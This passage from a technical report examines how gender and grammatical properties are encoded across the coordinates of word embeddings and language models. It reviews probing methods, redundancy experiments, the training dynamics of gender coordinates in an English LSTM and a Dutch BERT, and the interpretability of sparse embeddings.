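Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, avoided the retraining by using a Gaussian probe. For each value of the property, such as feminine or masculine, they calculated the average vector and the covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how each pair varies together. These define a normal (Gaussian) distribution. To classify a vector, the probe compares its likelihood under each distribution, weighted by how common each value is.

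This probe works for any subset of coordinates without further training. If a set of coordinates has a joint normal distribution, any subset of them does too, with the same averages and covariances, so one can ignore the other coordinates' rows and columns in the covariance matrix.

In an invented example with two coordinates, female words average (1, 0) and male words average (−1, 0). Within each group, both coordinates have a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.8. If the groups are equally large, the probe for coordinate 1 alone is right 84% of the time. Coordinate 2 has the same distribution in both groups, so a probe for it alone is no better than guessing. A probe that uses both coordinates is right 95% of the time. The two coordinates tend to rise and fall together for reasons unrelated to gender, so subtracting 0.8 times coordinate 2 from coordinate 1 cancels much of that variation.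 The group averages stay at 1 and −1, while the standard deviation within each group drops from 1 to 0.6.

A greedy search would find this pair, because coordinate 1 is useful alone and adding coordinate 2 improves the result. It could miss two coordinates that indicate gender only through their product, since neither would help by itself.

The Gaussian probe can draw curved boundaries between classes because each class has its own covariance matrix. It could therefore use the kind of coordinate that DensRay misses, with male words at both extremes and female words in the middle. Its main weakness is that it assumes normality, so it models coordinates that are far from normal badly, and adding one can make the predictions worse.

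### Grammar in 36 languages

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues searched for grammatical properties such as tense, number, case and gender in 36 languages. They used fastText vectors, which have 300 coordinates, and the last layer of a multilingual BERT. They fitted the probe on one set of sentences, chose coordinates on a second and measured the result on a third.

Their main measure was normalised mutual information, the share of the uncertainty about a label that the probe removes. It is 1 if the probe is always right and certain, and 0 if it does no better than knowing how common each label is. For Latin, the probe's accuracy averaged slightly over 65%, about the same as always guessing the most common label, and the mutual information was close to zero.

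On average, about 10 coordinates were enough for fastText and about 35 for BERT, and further coordinates added little. With only two coordinates, fastText scored 0.306, roughly twice as much as BERT. With 50, the gap narrowed to 0.053. FastText concentrated the information more for almost every property and language, except the Indic languages. The difference is smaller relative to the length of the vectors, because 10 coordinates are about 3% of fastText's 300 and 35 are about 5% of BERT's 768.

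Gender was one of three properties, along with number and animacy, that BERT encoded better than fastText when both had 50 coordinates. One likely reason is that a word's grammatical gender can depend on the sentence. The French adjective "rouge" (red) is masculine with a masculine noun and feminine with a feminine one, but fastText has only one vector for it.

These results concern only grammatical gender. The English data covered only number and tense, so the study doesn't locate the gender of "mother" or the stereotype attached to "nurse".

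Torroba Hennigen and colleagues also tested only whether the best 35 coordinates were enough for a probe. They did not delete those coordinates and fit a new probe to the other 733. Nor did they repeat the search in randomly rotated copies of the vectors, so we don't know whether a probe would have needed more than 35 arbitrary axes to do as well.

### A probe trained on random subsets

Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*, dropped the assumption of normality. They treated the subset of coordinates as the latent variable and trained a linear probe on randomly drawn subsets, with all other coordinates set to zero, so that the same weights would work for any subset. One version uses a separate weighted coin flip to decide whether to include each coordinate. The other, which generally did better, first draws the size of the subset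 and then its members.

They compared the probes on 29 combinations of language and property in multilingual BERT. The better version beat the Gaussian probe on mutual information in half of the experiments with random sets of 10 coordinates, and in 99% of those with sets of 250. With 50 coordinates, the Gaussian probe's average score was −1.20, which means that its probabilities were worse than using the frequency of each label. Its accuracy was higher, at 80% compared with 73%, but it assigned far too much probability to its wrong answers.

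The new probe predicted gender better in Arabic and Portuguese, which have two genders in the data, than in Russian and Polish, which have three. The scores for Russian and Polish also rose more slowly as coordinates were added, which Stańczak and colleagues take as a sign that the information is more spread out. But three groups are harder to separate than two and may need more than one direction, so the slower rise may be due more to the number of labels than to how BERT stores gender.

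For some pairs of languages, the 30 best gender coordinates overlapped significantly, compared with an overlap of about one expected by chance. This suggests that the languages share a gender direction in BERT. It doesn't show that the original axes are special, since a shared direction would also produce overlapping lists after a rotation.

### Ranking coordinates by their weights

A cheaper method is to train one linear probe on all the coordinates and rank them by the absolute size of their weights. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, did this for LSTM networks trained to translate or to predict the next word. They added two penalties to the probe's training loss:

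λ₁ × (sum of the absolute weights) + λ₂ × (sum of the squared weights).

The first pushes many weights to zero. On its own, it tends to keep only one of several coordinates that vary together, so the second pushes the probe to spread weight across them.

To measure how widely a category was spread, the group counted how many of the top coordinates made up a quarter of the total weight. Nouns, verbs and adjectives took several dozen, the end of a sentence fewer than ten, and names of months only a couple. Coordinate 1925 in the English–French model was highest for words like "August", "July" and "January", although "presidential" was also in its top ten. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) reports a similar contrast in later models, with verbs spread over many coordinates and interjections over few. A category with a dozen members is presumably easier to fit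 into one coordinate than an open-ended one, and words with a gender association are closer to open-ended.

Weights are an imperfect guide to which coordinates contain information. In the invented example, the best linear rule gives coordinate 1 a weight of 1 and coordinate 2 a weight of −0.8, although coordinate 2 is useless alone. Weights also depend on scale. Multiplying a coordinate by ten means the probe can make the same prediction with a tenth of the weight.

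Şenel's group studied how GloVe encodes categories of meaning, using a measure that needs no classifier. *Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (2017) explains that a high average alone does not show that a coordinate encodes a category. Words for jobs have similar averages on coordinates 221 (0.38) and 57 (0.44). But the whole vocabulary averages 0.37 on coordinate 221 and −0.05 on coordinate 57, so only coordinate 57 distinguishes jobs from other words.

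The study therefore scores each coordinate by the Bhattacharyya distance, which measures how little two distributions overlap. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ, it is

(difference between the averages)² / 8σ².

If σ were the same on both coordinates, the distance for jobs would be about 2,400 times as large on coordinate 57 (0.49²) as on coordinate 221 (0.01²). The full formula also counts differences in σ. Scoring coordinates one by one makes it easy to see how widely a category is spread across coordinates, but it would give coordinate 2 in the invented example a score of zero.

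### How a search inflates its own score

Choosing the best of hundreds of coordinates makes that coordinate look better than it is. Suppose 300 independent coordinates are all unrelated to gender. Someone tests each on 50 female and 50 male words, counting positive values as female or as male, whichever sorts more words correctly. A typical coordinate will sort about 54 of the 100 words correctly, but the best will sort about 65. On new words, the best coordinate's accuracy will be about 50%.

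Torroba Hennigen and colleagues avoided this inflation by measuring the final score on data not used in the search. However, new sentences still repeat many words from the training data. A Spanish probe that has learned to recognise the vector for "la" can label it feminine in every test sentence without using anything that feminine words have in common.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, used their random-label test to measure such memorisation. They gave every word a random part of speech, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred, and defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

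On vectors from the language model ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26 points. A small neural network did about as well on the real labels, at 97.3%, but scored 92.8% on the random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Reducing the network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered its score on the random labels to 80.6% and barely affected its score on the real ones.

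Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, applied the same check to the Gaussian probe on 156 combinations of language, property and layer in multilingual BERT. Beyond a certain number of coordinates, it was less selective than a linear probe in all of them. They also had each probe use the other's ranking of coordinates. In some cases, the Gaussian probe did better with its lowest-ranked coordinates than the linear probe did with its own highest-ranked ones. A high score can therefore come from a probe that memorises well rather than from a good choice of coordinates. For small sets of coordinates, however, the Gaussian ranking was the best, even when the linear probe used it.

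*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks as unlike real language, because a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb but always gets the same random label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random labels drops substantially when the vectors come from a randomised model, so this accuracy depends on the vectors as well as the probe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents selectivity as the way to check a probe's accuracy.

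A static embedding has only one vector for each word, so it is simpler to keep the test words out of the training list. Random labels are still useful for judging the search itself, because one can shuffle the labels and repeat the whole search to see how well the winning coordinate does by chance.

### Many sets can be sufficient

To see how much information lies outside the best coordinates, Dalvi and colleagues kept only the top or bottom tenth of their ranking. They first set all other coordinates to zero and reused the old probe, then trained a new one on the coordinates they had kept. The accuracies for English parts of speech in a translation model were:

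| Coordinates kept | Old probe | New probe |
|---|---|---|
| All | 93.5% | 93.5% |
| Top 10% | 69.8% | 89.1% |
| Bottom 10% | 15.8% | 80.6% |

The bottom tenth of the coordinates looks nearly worthless with the old probe, but the new probe recovers most of the part-of-speech labels from it. However, giving each word its most frequent part of speech, without using any vectors, already scores 91.6%. The new probes may therefore mainly be identifying the word, rather than detecting a separate code for nouns and verbs.

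Stańczak and colleagues provide a cleaner test of redundancy, because they chose coordinates at random. For six combinations of language and property, including gender in Portuguese, they trained a new probe for each random set. The averages were:

| Random coordinates | 10 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 | All 768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 58% | 75% | 80% | 89% | 93% | 94% |
| Share of uncertainty removed | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

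With 250 random coordinates, the probes removed 86% as much uncertainty as with all 768. If the vector were split at random into three parts of 256 coordinates, each part should do about as well. The 35 coordinates that a greedy search finds are therefore probably one good set among many, and deleting them would leave much of the information in place. By the definitions used here, these grammatical properties look distributed, even though a few dozen coordinates are enough to read them.

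Small sets of coordinates can be even more effective when a model is trained for a single task. *Few Dimensions are Enough* (2025) examines BERT models that were each fine-tuned (trained further) for one classification task. On all tasks but one, the best set of two or three coordinates did almost as well on the test data as the full vector. This is less surprising than for an ordinary embedding, because fine-tuning pushes the whole vector towards predicting one label.

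### Deleting half the coordinates of newer embeddings

Recent studies have found similar redundancy in text embedding models, which produce one vector for a whole passage. In *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, Takeshita et al. (2025) tested six such models on 14 datasets for retrieval (finding documents that match a query) and 12 for classification. Deleting a random half of the coordinates lowered performance by less than 10%, and which half they deleted made little difference. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) likewise found no important difference between keeping the first coordinates and keeping random ones.

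Takeshita and colleagues suggest that deleting coordinates at random lowers performance only slightly because it removes harmful coordinates along with useful ones. When they deleted coordinates one at a time, many deletions improved the results. In a model called Contriever, this was true of 498 of the 768 coordinates on the retrieval tasks. They also tested whether the loss is small because many coordinates vary together and so repeat the same information. They trained two models further, which weakened the correlations between coordinates, but the loss from deleting half of them hardly changed.

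That explanation needs more support, because the individual effects were tiny. In the model E5-large, deleting any one of the 1,024 coordinates left the average classification score between about 0.714 and 0.715. Even if no single coordinate mattered, many deletions would appear to improve the score by chance. Deleting all the apparently harmful coordinates together did raise one model's retrieval score, but that gain may be inflated if the coordinates were chosen and tested on the same datasets. A simpler possible explanation is that retrieval compares vectors by a sum over all coordinates, and a random half of the terms in a long sum usually ranks documents in nearly the same order as the full sum.

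Deleting dimensions harms language models more. Takeshita and colleagues deleted half of the final vector that Llama 3.1 8B uses to choose the next word. Its score on a test of general knowledge fell from 68% to 58%, but its score on school mathematics problems fell from 76% to about 1%. A small loss in each prediction may add up when the model writes a long solution. Dimensions that are redundant for one task may therefore matter for another, and none of these experiments tested gender.

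Some newer models also have coordinates that are not interchangeable, because their developers use Matryoshka training, which trains the first part of a vector to work as a shorter embedding by itself. *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026) names Gemini Embedding and Qwen3-Embedding as examples. A rotation would change the training loss of these models by mixing early coordinates with late ones, whereas it would not change GloVe's loss. Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues found in *To MRL or not to MRL* (2026) that models can withstand moderate shortening without Matryoshka training. The training matters mainly when very few coordinates remain. An early coordinate may be more important than a late one, but this ordering alone doesn't give it a meaning we can name.

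### Coordinates that encode a property and coordinates a model uses

A probe can find coordinates that encode gender even if the model makes little use of them. Antverg and Belinkov tested whether the model uses such coordinates by changing selected ones inside multilingual BERT and checking which word it then produced. If the change succeeded, a Spanish word such as "bonito" (pretty, masculine) would become "bonita" (feminine), with nothing else altered.

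Setting coordinates to zero had little effect. In most cases, the researchers could zero about 400 of the 768 coordinates in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without affecting the output. Zeroing 50 top-ranked coordinates for Spanish gender in layer 2 caused errors on 1% of words, and none of these errors changed a word's gender. The remaining 718 coordinates may hold enough of the same information, so this result doesn't show that BERT ignores the 50 that were zeroed.

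Moving the coordinates towards the other gender worked much better. For each selected coordinate, the researchers took the difference between its average values for the two genders, multiplied it by up to 8 and added the result to the coordinate. They used the largest multipliers for the highest-ranked coordinates. Changing the same 50 coordinates this way produced a different word 49% of the time, and 37% of all outputs were the right word in the wrong gender.

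These 50 coordinates came from a ranking that uses no probe and orders coordinates by the difference between the averages of the two classes. It was usually the weakest of the three rankings when judged by how well probes could read the chosen coordinates. But it was the best for changing Spanish gender in layer 2, where the ranking by weights reached 29% with 50 coordinates and the Gaussian ranking reached 25% with 80. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the coordinates that encode a property overlap with the ones the model uses but are not the same.

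However, the comparison favours the simple ranking, which selects the coordinates with the largest differences between averages. The size of each change is proportional to that difference, so this ranking also produces the largest changes. A factor of 8 may push the vector well outside its normal range. The experiment shows that changing 50 coordinates can often switch a word's grammatical gender, but not that BERT normally relies on those 50 to determine it.

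## How gender settles in the coordinates during training

Searching a finished model can show which coordinates hold gender information, but not how it got there. To study the process, two groups each trained a language model from scratch, saved copies of it during training (checkpoints) and tested how well each copy's coordinates predicted gender. *The Birth of Bias* (Van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues, 2022) found that most of the gender information in an English model became concentrated in one coordinate. *Is She Even Relevant?* (Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove, 2026) found no such coordinate in a Dutch model.

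The English model is an LSTM, which processes a text one word at a time and predicts the next word, updating a memory at every step. The Dutch model is a BERT, a transformer that processes a whole passage at once and learns by filling in hidden words from the words on both sides. Both models first look up each word, or fragment of a word, in a table of vectors. Van der Wal and colleagues tested these static vectors. Klein and colleagues tested the vectors from BERT's last layer, which depend on the sentence.

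### One coordinate in an English LSTM

Van der Wal and colleagues trained their LSTM on about 90 million words of Wikipedia for 40 epochs, or passes through the text. They did this three times, with different random seeds. At each checkpoint, they trained linear probes on 82 pairs of words such as "he" and "she" or "son" and "daughter", keeping a fifth of the data for testing.

A probe that used all the coordinates reached about 85% accuracy by the end of the first epoch and settled at around 93% after three. A probe that used only the best coordinate started at chance and settled at around 90% after about four epochs. A third probe used all the coordinates except that one. At first it did as well as the full probe, but it got worse during the first epoch and fell behind the single-coordinate probe in the second.

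The gap between 93% and 90% is about one word, because the test set is a fifth of the 164 words, or about 33. The test may also have been easier than it looks, because the list has only about 40 basic pairs and the rest are plurals and capitalised forms. A probe that has seen "kings" in training will probably get "king" right.

By this report's definitions, the coordinate nearly passes the sufficiency test but fails the necessity test, because the other coordinates still hold some gender information. Gender in this LSTM is therefore mostly, but not fully, localised.

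### Three phases

Van der Wal and colleagues divide the process into three phases. In the formation phase, roughly the first 30% of epoch 1, the coordinate that best predicts gender keeps changing, and none of these early coordinates is the final one. In the consolidation phase, which lasts until about epoch 3, the final coordinate gets steadily better at predicting gender while the rest get worse. In the specialisation phase, the model strengthens the pattern it already has.

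The model could distinguish male from female words before it had a gender coordinate. The information was spread across coordinates before it became concentrated, which is a good reason not to judge a model from one early checkpoint. The boundaries between the phases are less certain because the accuracy curves are gradual.

Stereotypes about occupations developed at the same time. The group projected 54 occupation words onto a gender direction fitted to nine word pairs. The average size of the projections grew fastest in the first half of epoch 1 and levelled off in the last 20 epochs. The training procedure lowered the learning rate at epoch 20, which may explain part of the levelling off. "Nurse", which occurred 783 times in the text, leaned female earlier than "receptionist", which occurred 66 times. During the formation phase, the best predictor of an occupation's bias was how often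 the word occurred. By the end of consolidation, the correlation between an occupation's bias and its share of women in the United States had reached about 0.4.

Much larger models also acquire their biases early. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 780 checkpoints, mostly from the OLMo 2 and Pythia families, and measured how often a model gives a stereotyped sentence a higher probability than a matching anti-stereotyped one. In the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, this rate rose most steeply in the first 7% of pre-training and then stayed fairly stable, even through the later training that turns a model into an assistant. The study tracked the models' predictions but not their coordinates, so it doesn't show whether a gender coordinate formed in these models too.

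### Female words on one coordinate, male words on the rest

Van der Wal and colleagues measured how far each word lay from the boundary between "female" and "male". They found that mainly female words stood out from the rest on the LSTM's gender coordinate, while mainly male words stood out on the remaining coordinates.

Suppose such a coordinate is 1 for "mother" and "queen" and 0 for "father", "king" and "table". It would score well on the usual test, because a threshold at 0.5 separates the two female words from the two male ones. But the coordinate only marks female words, so it cannot distinguish "father" from "table". A probe trained only on male and female words would not reveal this.

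An earlier study of an LSTM with nearly the same design suggests why a model might work this way. Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, split the model's predictions into contributions from the words in the sentence and contributions from its intercepts, the constants that the network adds regardless of the input. The output intercept was 7.75 for "he" and 6.09 for "she", which makes "he" about five times as likely, all else being equal. When they counted only the contributions of the intercepts, the model preferred "he" in every sentence. The network therefore has a built-in male default and predicts "she" only when the words in the sentence provide evidence for it.

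That evidence has to be strong. The model preferred "he" only 1.2% of the time in sentences about two people who were female by definition, such as a nun and a bride, but 84.6% of the time when the two people had stereotypically female jobs.

Frequency alone can't explain the default to "he", which was nearly four times as common as "she" in the training text. Jumelet and colleagues found a similar default for singular verbs, even though the plural forms of their test verbs were over five times as common as the singular ones.

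### Removing gender at two points in training

The experiments so far are correlational. To find out whether the gender information in the vectors affects what the LSTM does, Van der Wal and colleagues subtracted one gender direction after another, much as Elazar and colleagues did with grammatical properties in BERT. They ran ten rounds on the vectors from the end of epoch 1 and ten on those from the end of epoch 40.

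They measured the effect with 276 template sentences, such as "A janitor is playing the guitar". "Janitor" counted as male-biased if the LSTM's final states for the janitor sentences were, on average, more similar to its states for the same sentences with "man" than with "woman". Before any editing, this measure correlated at 0.6 with the bias in the word vectors.

Removal worked much better at epoch 40 than at epoch 1. The bias was higher before the edit but much lower after it. This is consistent with gender having become more concentrated and so easier to remove, although 39 more epochs of training change other things too. Up to three rounds of removal did little harm to the model's predictions or to the similarities between words, but the predictions got worse from the fourth round on.

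The need for several rounds is itself informative. If one coordinate had held all the gender information, a single round could have removed it.

In the word vectors, the first round greatly reduced female bias across four female-biased occupations (receptionist, nurse, librarian and therapist) but increased male bias across four male-biased ones (mechanic, engineer, scientist and architect). It took a few more rounds for both to fall clearly. This fits the finding that the dominant coordinate mainly marks female words.

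Part of the increase may come from the measurement. After the first direction is removed, every word has a projection of zero on it, so any remaining bias must be measured along a newly fitted direction. That direction relies on the remaining information, which is mostly about male words. The scores before and after the first round are therefore not directly comparable, because they measure bias along different directions.

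In the template sentences, the first round instead reduced the male bias more. Van der Wal and colleagues have no explanation for this. The result may not hold for other occupations, since there were only four on each side.

### No single gender coordinate in a Dutch BERT

Klein and colleagues set out to repeat this analysis on a transformer. They trained a BERT with 12 layers and 768 coordinates for 100 epochs on 508 Dutch books, about 26 million words. They report 60 gendered word pairs, but their table of word counts lists 31 pairs, or 62 words. They took up to 200 occurrences of each word, which gave almost 10,000 vectors. They put all occurrences of a given word in either the training data or the test data, so memorising words would not help a probe.

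The accuracy of the full probe rose from 50% to above 92%, with little improvement after epoch 20. The best single coordinate, number 211, reached just over 77%. This may overstate how well it predicts gender, because the best of 768 uninformative coordinates could get about 70% of 62 words right by chance. The full probe's accuracy stayed above 92% without coordinate 211. Four other coordinates (270, 586, 721 and 604) were also fairly good predictors on their own.

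Coordinate 211 therefore clearly fails both tests. Deleting it from every vector would do almost nothing to hide gender from a linear probe.

Klein and colleagues report that, as in the LSTM, female information is concentrated in fewer coordinates than male information. They base this on the recall of single-coordinate probes, which is the share of each gender's vectors that a probe labels correctly. Male recall was high on many coordinates, while female recall varied more, from below 10% on several to 74% on the best.

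This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the many coordinates with high male recall and low female recall may simply lack gender information. A probe on such a coordinate can do no better than give every vector the more common label, which was "male" in this data (5,170 male vectors and 4,798 female ones). Its male recall would then be 100% and its female recall 0%.

The group's sentence test is better evidence of a male default, though it doesn't show which coordinates are responsible. They put professions into sentences such as "De vrouw is een directeur" (the woman is a director) and checked which side of the gender direction the profession's vector fell on. Many Dutch professions have a form with a female ending, such as "directrice", and an unmarked form that can refer to anyone. The published accuracies for the unmarked forms convert into these shares of vectors on the male side:

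| Unmarked profession | Subject is a man | Subject is a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly male, such as "directeur" (director) | 93% | 91% |
| Mostly female, such as "verpleger" (nurse) | 40% | 40% |

The subject of the sentence made almost no difference. The default was also stronger for men's jobs, which fell on the male side more than 90% of the time, while women's jobs fell on the female side only 60% of the time. But when the subject was a woman in a mostly male profession, 83% of the vectors with a female ending fell on the female side, compared with 9% of those without one. Klein and colleagues caution that their gender direction may mix word endings with stereotypes.

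Other systems show related asymmetries. *Are We Paying Attention to Her?* (2025) found that translation models often keep the masculine form of a typically male profession even when the sentence says "she", while the reverse error is not a problem. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026) looked for units inside the layers of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 that respond to one gender. On one of its two datasets, it found far more feminine units than masculine ones in Qwen, but not in Llama. The Qwen result supports the idea that models mark female words explicitly, but not that they do so in fewer places.

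### What could explain the difference

| | English LSTM | Dutch BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 90 million words of Wikipedia | 26 million words of books |
| Training runs | 3 | 1 |
| Vectors tested | Input table, one per word | Last layer, one per occurrence |
| All coordinates | 93% | 92% |
| Best coordinate alone | 90% | 77% |
| All but the best coordinate | Lower than the best alone | 92% |

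The two studies differ in almost everything except the question, so neither can isolate the cause.

Context is one possible explanation for the lower score of coordinate 211. In BERT, the value of a coordinate for "moeder" (mother) varies from sentence to sentence, and this variation can push some occurrences across the threshold. A probe that uses all the coordinates can cancel much of the variation, so context could lower the score of coordinate 211 without gender being any more spread out. But context doesn't explain why a probe does just as well using only the other 767 coordinates. The sentence test also suggests that context moves BERT's vectors very little along the gender direction.

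The grammar results of Torroba Hennigen and colleagues are also consistent with a difference between static and contextual vectors, since fastText needed fewer coordinates than BERT's last layer to capture grammatical information. In some cases, two fastText coordinates gave half as much information as 50. But static vectors don't always concentrate a concept in a few coordinates. Rothe and colleagues found sentiment spread widely over the original coordinates of their static vectors.

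The architecture offers a more specific explanation, because Van der Wal and colleagues made one change to the usual LSTM. Their model uses the same table of vectors to read words and to predict them. It scores each possible next word by the dot product of that word's vector and the network's output h (plus an intercept). Every number in h has the form

h = o × tanh(c),

where c is the matching number in the memory, tanh squeezes it to between −1 and 1, and o is a gate between 0 and 1. No number in h can therefore exceed 1. If h is (0.9, 0.9), turning the axes by 45 degrees would make it (1.27, 0), which the network cannot produce. The word vectors share their axes with h, so rotating them would change what the model can compute, unlike in GloVe.

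BERT's last-layer vectors face almost no such constraint because, apart from a normalisation step, they go straight into a matrix that could absorb a rotation. This would explain why gender could settle on one axis in the LSTM and not in BERT. Neither group tested this explanation, which would require an LSTM with separate tables for reading and predicting. It is consistent with *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019), which found that two units were mainly responsible for storing whether a distant subject was singular or plural.

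Some evidence suggests that the axes in transformers are close to arbitrary. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compared nine small Pythia models that differed only in their random seed. After a rotation, the internal vectors of one model matched those of another well, and that rotation was statistically indistinguishable from a random one. If the same is true of BERT, gender is probably spread over many coordinates, and coordinate 211 would not have the same meaning in a second training run.

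The optimiser may also affect how a model arranges information across its coordinates. In a small matrix problem, Singh found that rotating the starting point changed Adam's solution by about a third of its size but did not make it systematically better or worse. Two equally good models may therefore arrange the same information differently.

Language and text could matter too. Klein and colleagues had to leave out the most common Dutch pronouns because "zij" means both "she" and "they" and "haar" means both "her" and "hair". The English list includes "he" and "she", which are probably among the words that shape the gender coordinate most. The Dutch list also lacks plurals and capitalised forms.

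Finally, there was only one Dutch model. *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models* (2022) reports that BERT models trained with different seeds had only weakly correlated bias scores for professions. Yahia and colleagues found that ten Pythia models with different seeds followed similar curves and ended with similar overall bias, but their scores for physical-appearance bias varied by 19 percentage points. The general course of training is probably more repeatable than the details.

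The most useful next experiment would be to run the same probes on the input table of the Dutch BERT at the same checkpoints, which would take little compute. If a gender coordinate appeared there, the choice of layer would explain much of the difference.

### What the asymmetry means for editing

If one coordinate mainly marks female words, deleting it removes much of what identifies "mother" but leaves much of what identifies "father", so the vectors do not become neutral.

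An average can hide an increase in bias for some words. Suppose "nurse" has a bias of −0.6 and "engineer" a bias of 0.3, where negative values mean female bias. After an edit, they have −0.1 and 0.4. The average size of the bias has dropped from 0.45 to 0.25, but "engineer" is more biased than before. Anyone who edits an embedding should therefore report female and male bias separately, and do so after more than one round of removal.

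The male default may also lie outside the word vectors. In the LSTM that Jumelet and colleagues studied, it was largely in the intercepts, which editing the word vectors does not change. Removing the evidence for "she" could then make such a model default to "he" more often.

The effect of an edit also depends on when in training it is made. Van der Wal and colleagues expect that large language models have seen enough gendered words to be well into the specialisation phase for gender. For groups that the training text mentions less often, the same models may still be in an earlier phase, where the information is more spread out and harder to remove without damage.

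## Whether people can read the dimensions

Probes and checkpoints show what a classifier can get out of a coordinate. Many researchers instead want a coordinate that a person can understand by looking at the words with the highest values on it. If gender had its own coordinate, the top words should make that obvious.

### The word intrusion test

The usual measure of readability is the word intrusion test, which *From communities to interpretable network and word embedding* (2024) calls the de facto standard. It is the odd-one-out task that Şenel and colleagues used, in which people try to spot an outsider among the top words of one coordinate. Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell (2012), in *Learning Effective and Interpretable Semantic Models using Non-Negative Sparse Embedding*, used lists such as this one:

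bathroom, closet, attic, balcony, quickly, toilet

The outsider is "quickly", since the other five are parts of a house. Someone who guesses will be right one time in six, or 17%. Most later studies use four top words and one outsider, so a guess is right 20% of the time.

The outsider comes from the bottom half of the ranking on the tested coordinate, but it must be in the top 10% on some other coordinate. Otherwise people might pick it out just because it is an odd word. Some lists are still much easier than others. "Quickly" is the only adverb in its list, but in "naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity", it takes more thought to see that "identity" is the outsider.

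*Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* objects that the test needs human effort for every evaluation and gives only a yes or no for each coordinate. Several studies have therefore replaced the people with a formula or a language model, which affects the results.

### Sparse embeddings

Murphy and colleagues started from how people describe things. When psychologists ask for the properties of an object, people typically list 10 to 20, and nobody mentions that dogs have no wheels. The group therefore wanted each word to have positive values on a few coordinates and zeros on the rest. Their method approximates a word's original vector x as a weighted sum of k directions,

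x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₖdₖ,

where the weights a are the word's new coordinates and cannot be negative. Training chooses the weights and the directions to minimise

(squared error of the approximation) + 0.05 × (sum of the weights),

added up over all words. The second part pushes many weights to exactly zero. The directions can have a length of at most 1, because otherwise training could avoid the penalty by making the directions longer and the weights smaller.

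In the sparse embedding with 300 coordinates, the average word had nonzero values on about 29. Crowd workers picked out the word that didn't belong for 92% of the coordinates, compared with 46% for an ordinary 300-coordinate embedding made from the same data by singular value decomposition. The coordinate with the largest weight for "pear" had "action", "records" and "government" among its top words in the ordinary embedding, and "raspberry", "peach" and "pear" in the sparse one.

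Male and female words lie on opposite sides of zero along a gender direction, but they cannot do so on one coordinate of this embedding because its values cannot be negative. The embedding needs either a coordinate for each gender or one that marks female words and leaves male words at zero, like the gender coordinate in the English LSTM.

*Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2015) applied a similar penalty to finished embeddings and increased the number of coordinates, from 300 to 3,000 for GloVe. More than 90% of the new values were zero. Three judges found the outsider 71% of the time on average, up from 57% with the original vectors. But the test covered only the 25 coordinates that varied most in each embedding, and those may be the easiest to read.

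A retest suggests that they are. Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017), in *SPINE*, used the same method to make vectors with 1,000 coordinates and drew 300 of them at random. They compared them with the original vectors and with their own method, SPINE:

| Starting vectors | Original coordinates | Faruqui and colleagues' method | SPINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 23.0% | 28.2% | 68.4% |
| word2vec | 26.1% | 41.8% | 74.8% |

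With 300 questions, guessing would usually score between about 15% and 25%, so people could read GloVe's original coordinates no better than chance. The word2vec coordinates did only slightly better. (The two studies also used different judges and partly different embeddings, so the choice of coordinates may not explain the whole gap between 57% and these figures.)

SPINE is an autoencoder that turns 300 numbers into 1,000, each between 0 and 1, and then reconstructs the 300. Besides the reconstruction error, its training loss has two penalties. One applies when a coordinate's average value over all words exceeds 0.15. That alone would allow every word to have 0.15 on every coordinate, so the other penalty adds

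z × (1 − z)

for each value z. This is 0.25 when z is 0.5 and zero when z is 0 or 1, so it pushes values towards one end or the other.

People guess some outsiders correctly by chance, so a score of 68% overstates the share of coordinates they can read. If they always succeed on readable coordinates and guess on the others, about 60% of SPINE's coordinates are readable for GloVe and about 69% for word2vec.

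When Subramanian and colleagues used 2,000 coordinates or more, the dimensions became easier to read, but the vectors did much worse on other tasks. In the extreme case, where every word had its own coordinate, anyone could read the embedding, but it would contain no information about how words are related.

### What coherent top words leave open

It is tempting to see "mother", "aunt" and "sister" at the top of a coordinate and call it the gender coordinate. The intrusion test supports only the claim that these top words belong together. Whether the coordinate predicts gender for all words is a separate claim, and whether the other coordinates are free of gender is another. An invented sparse embedding shows how far apart they can be:

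| Word | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| mother | 0.9 | 0 |
| aunt | 0.8 | 0 |
| actress | 0 | 0.9 |
| waitress | 0 | 0.8 |
| father | 0 | 0 |
| actor | 0 | 0 |

With more words of the same kinds, both coordinates would pass the intrusion test easily. But a probe that uses only coordinate 1 sorts just four of the six words correctly, because it cannot separate "actress" from "actor". If someone deletes coordinate 1, coordinate 2 still identifies "actress" and "waitress".

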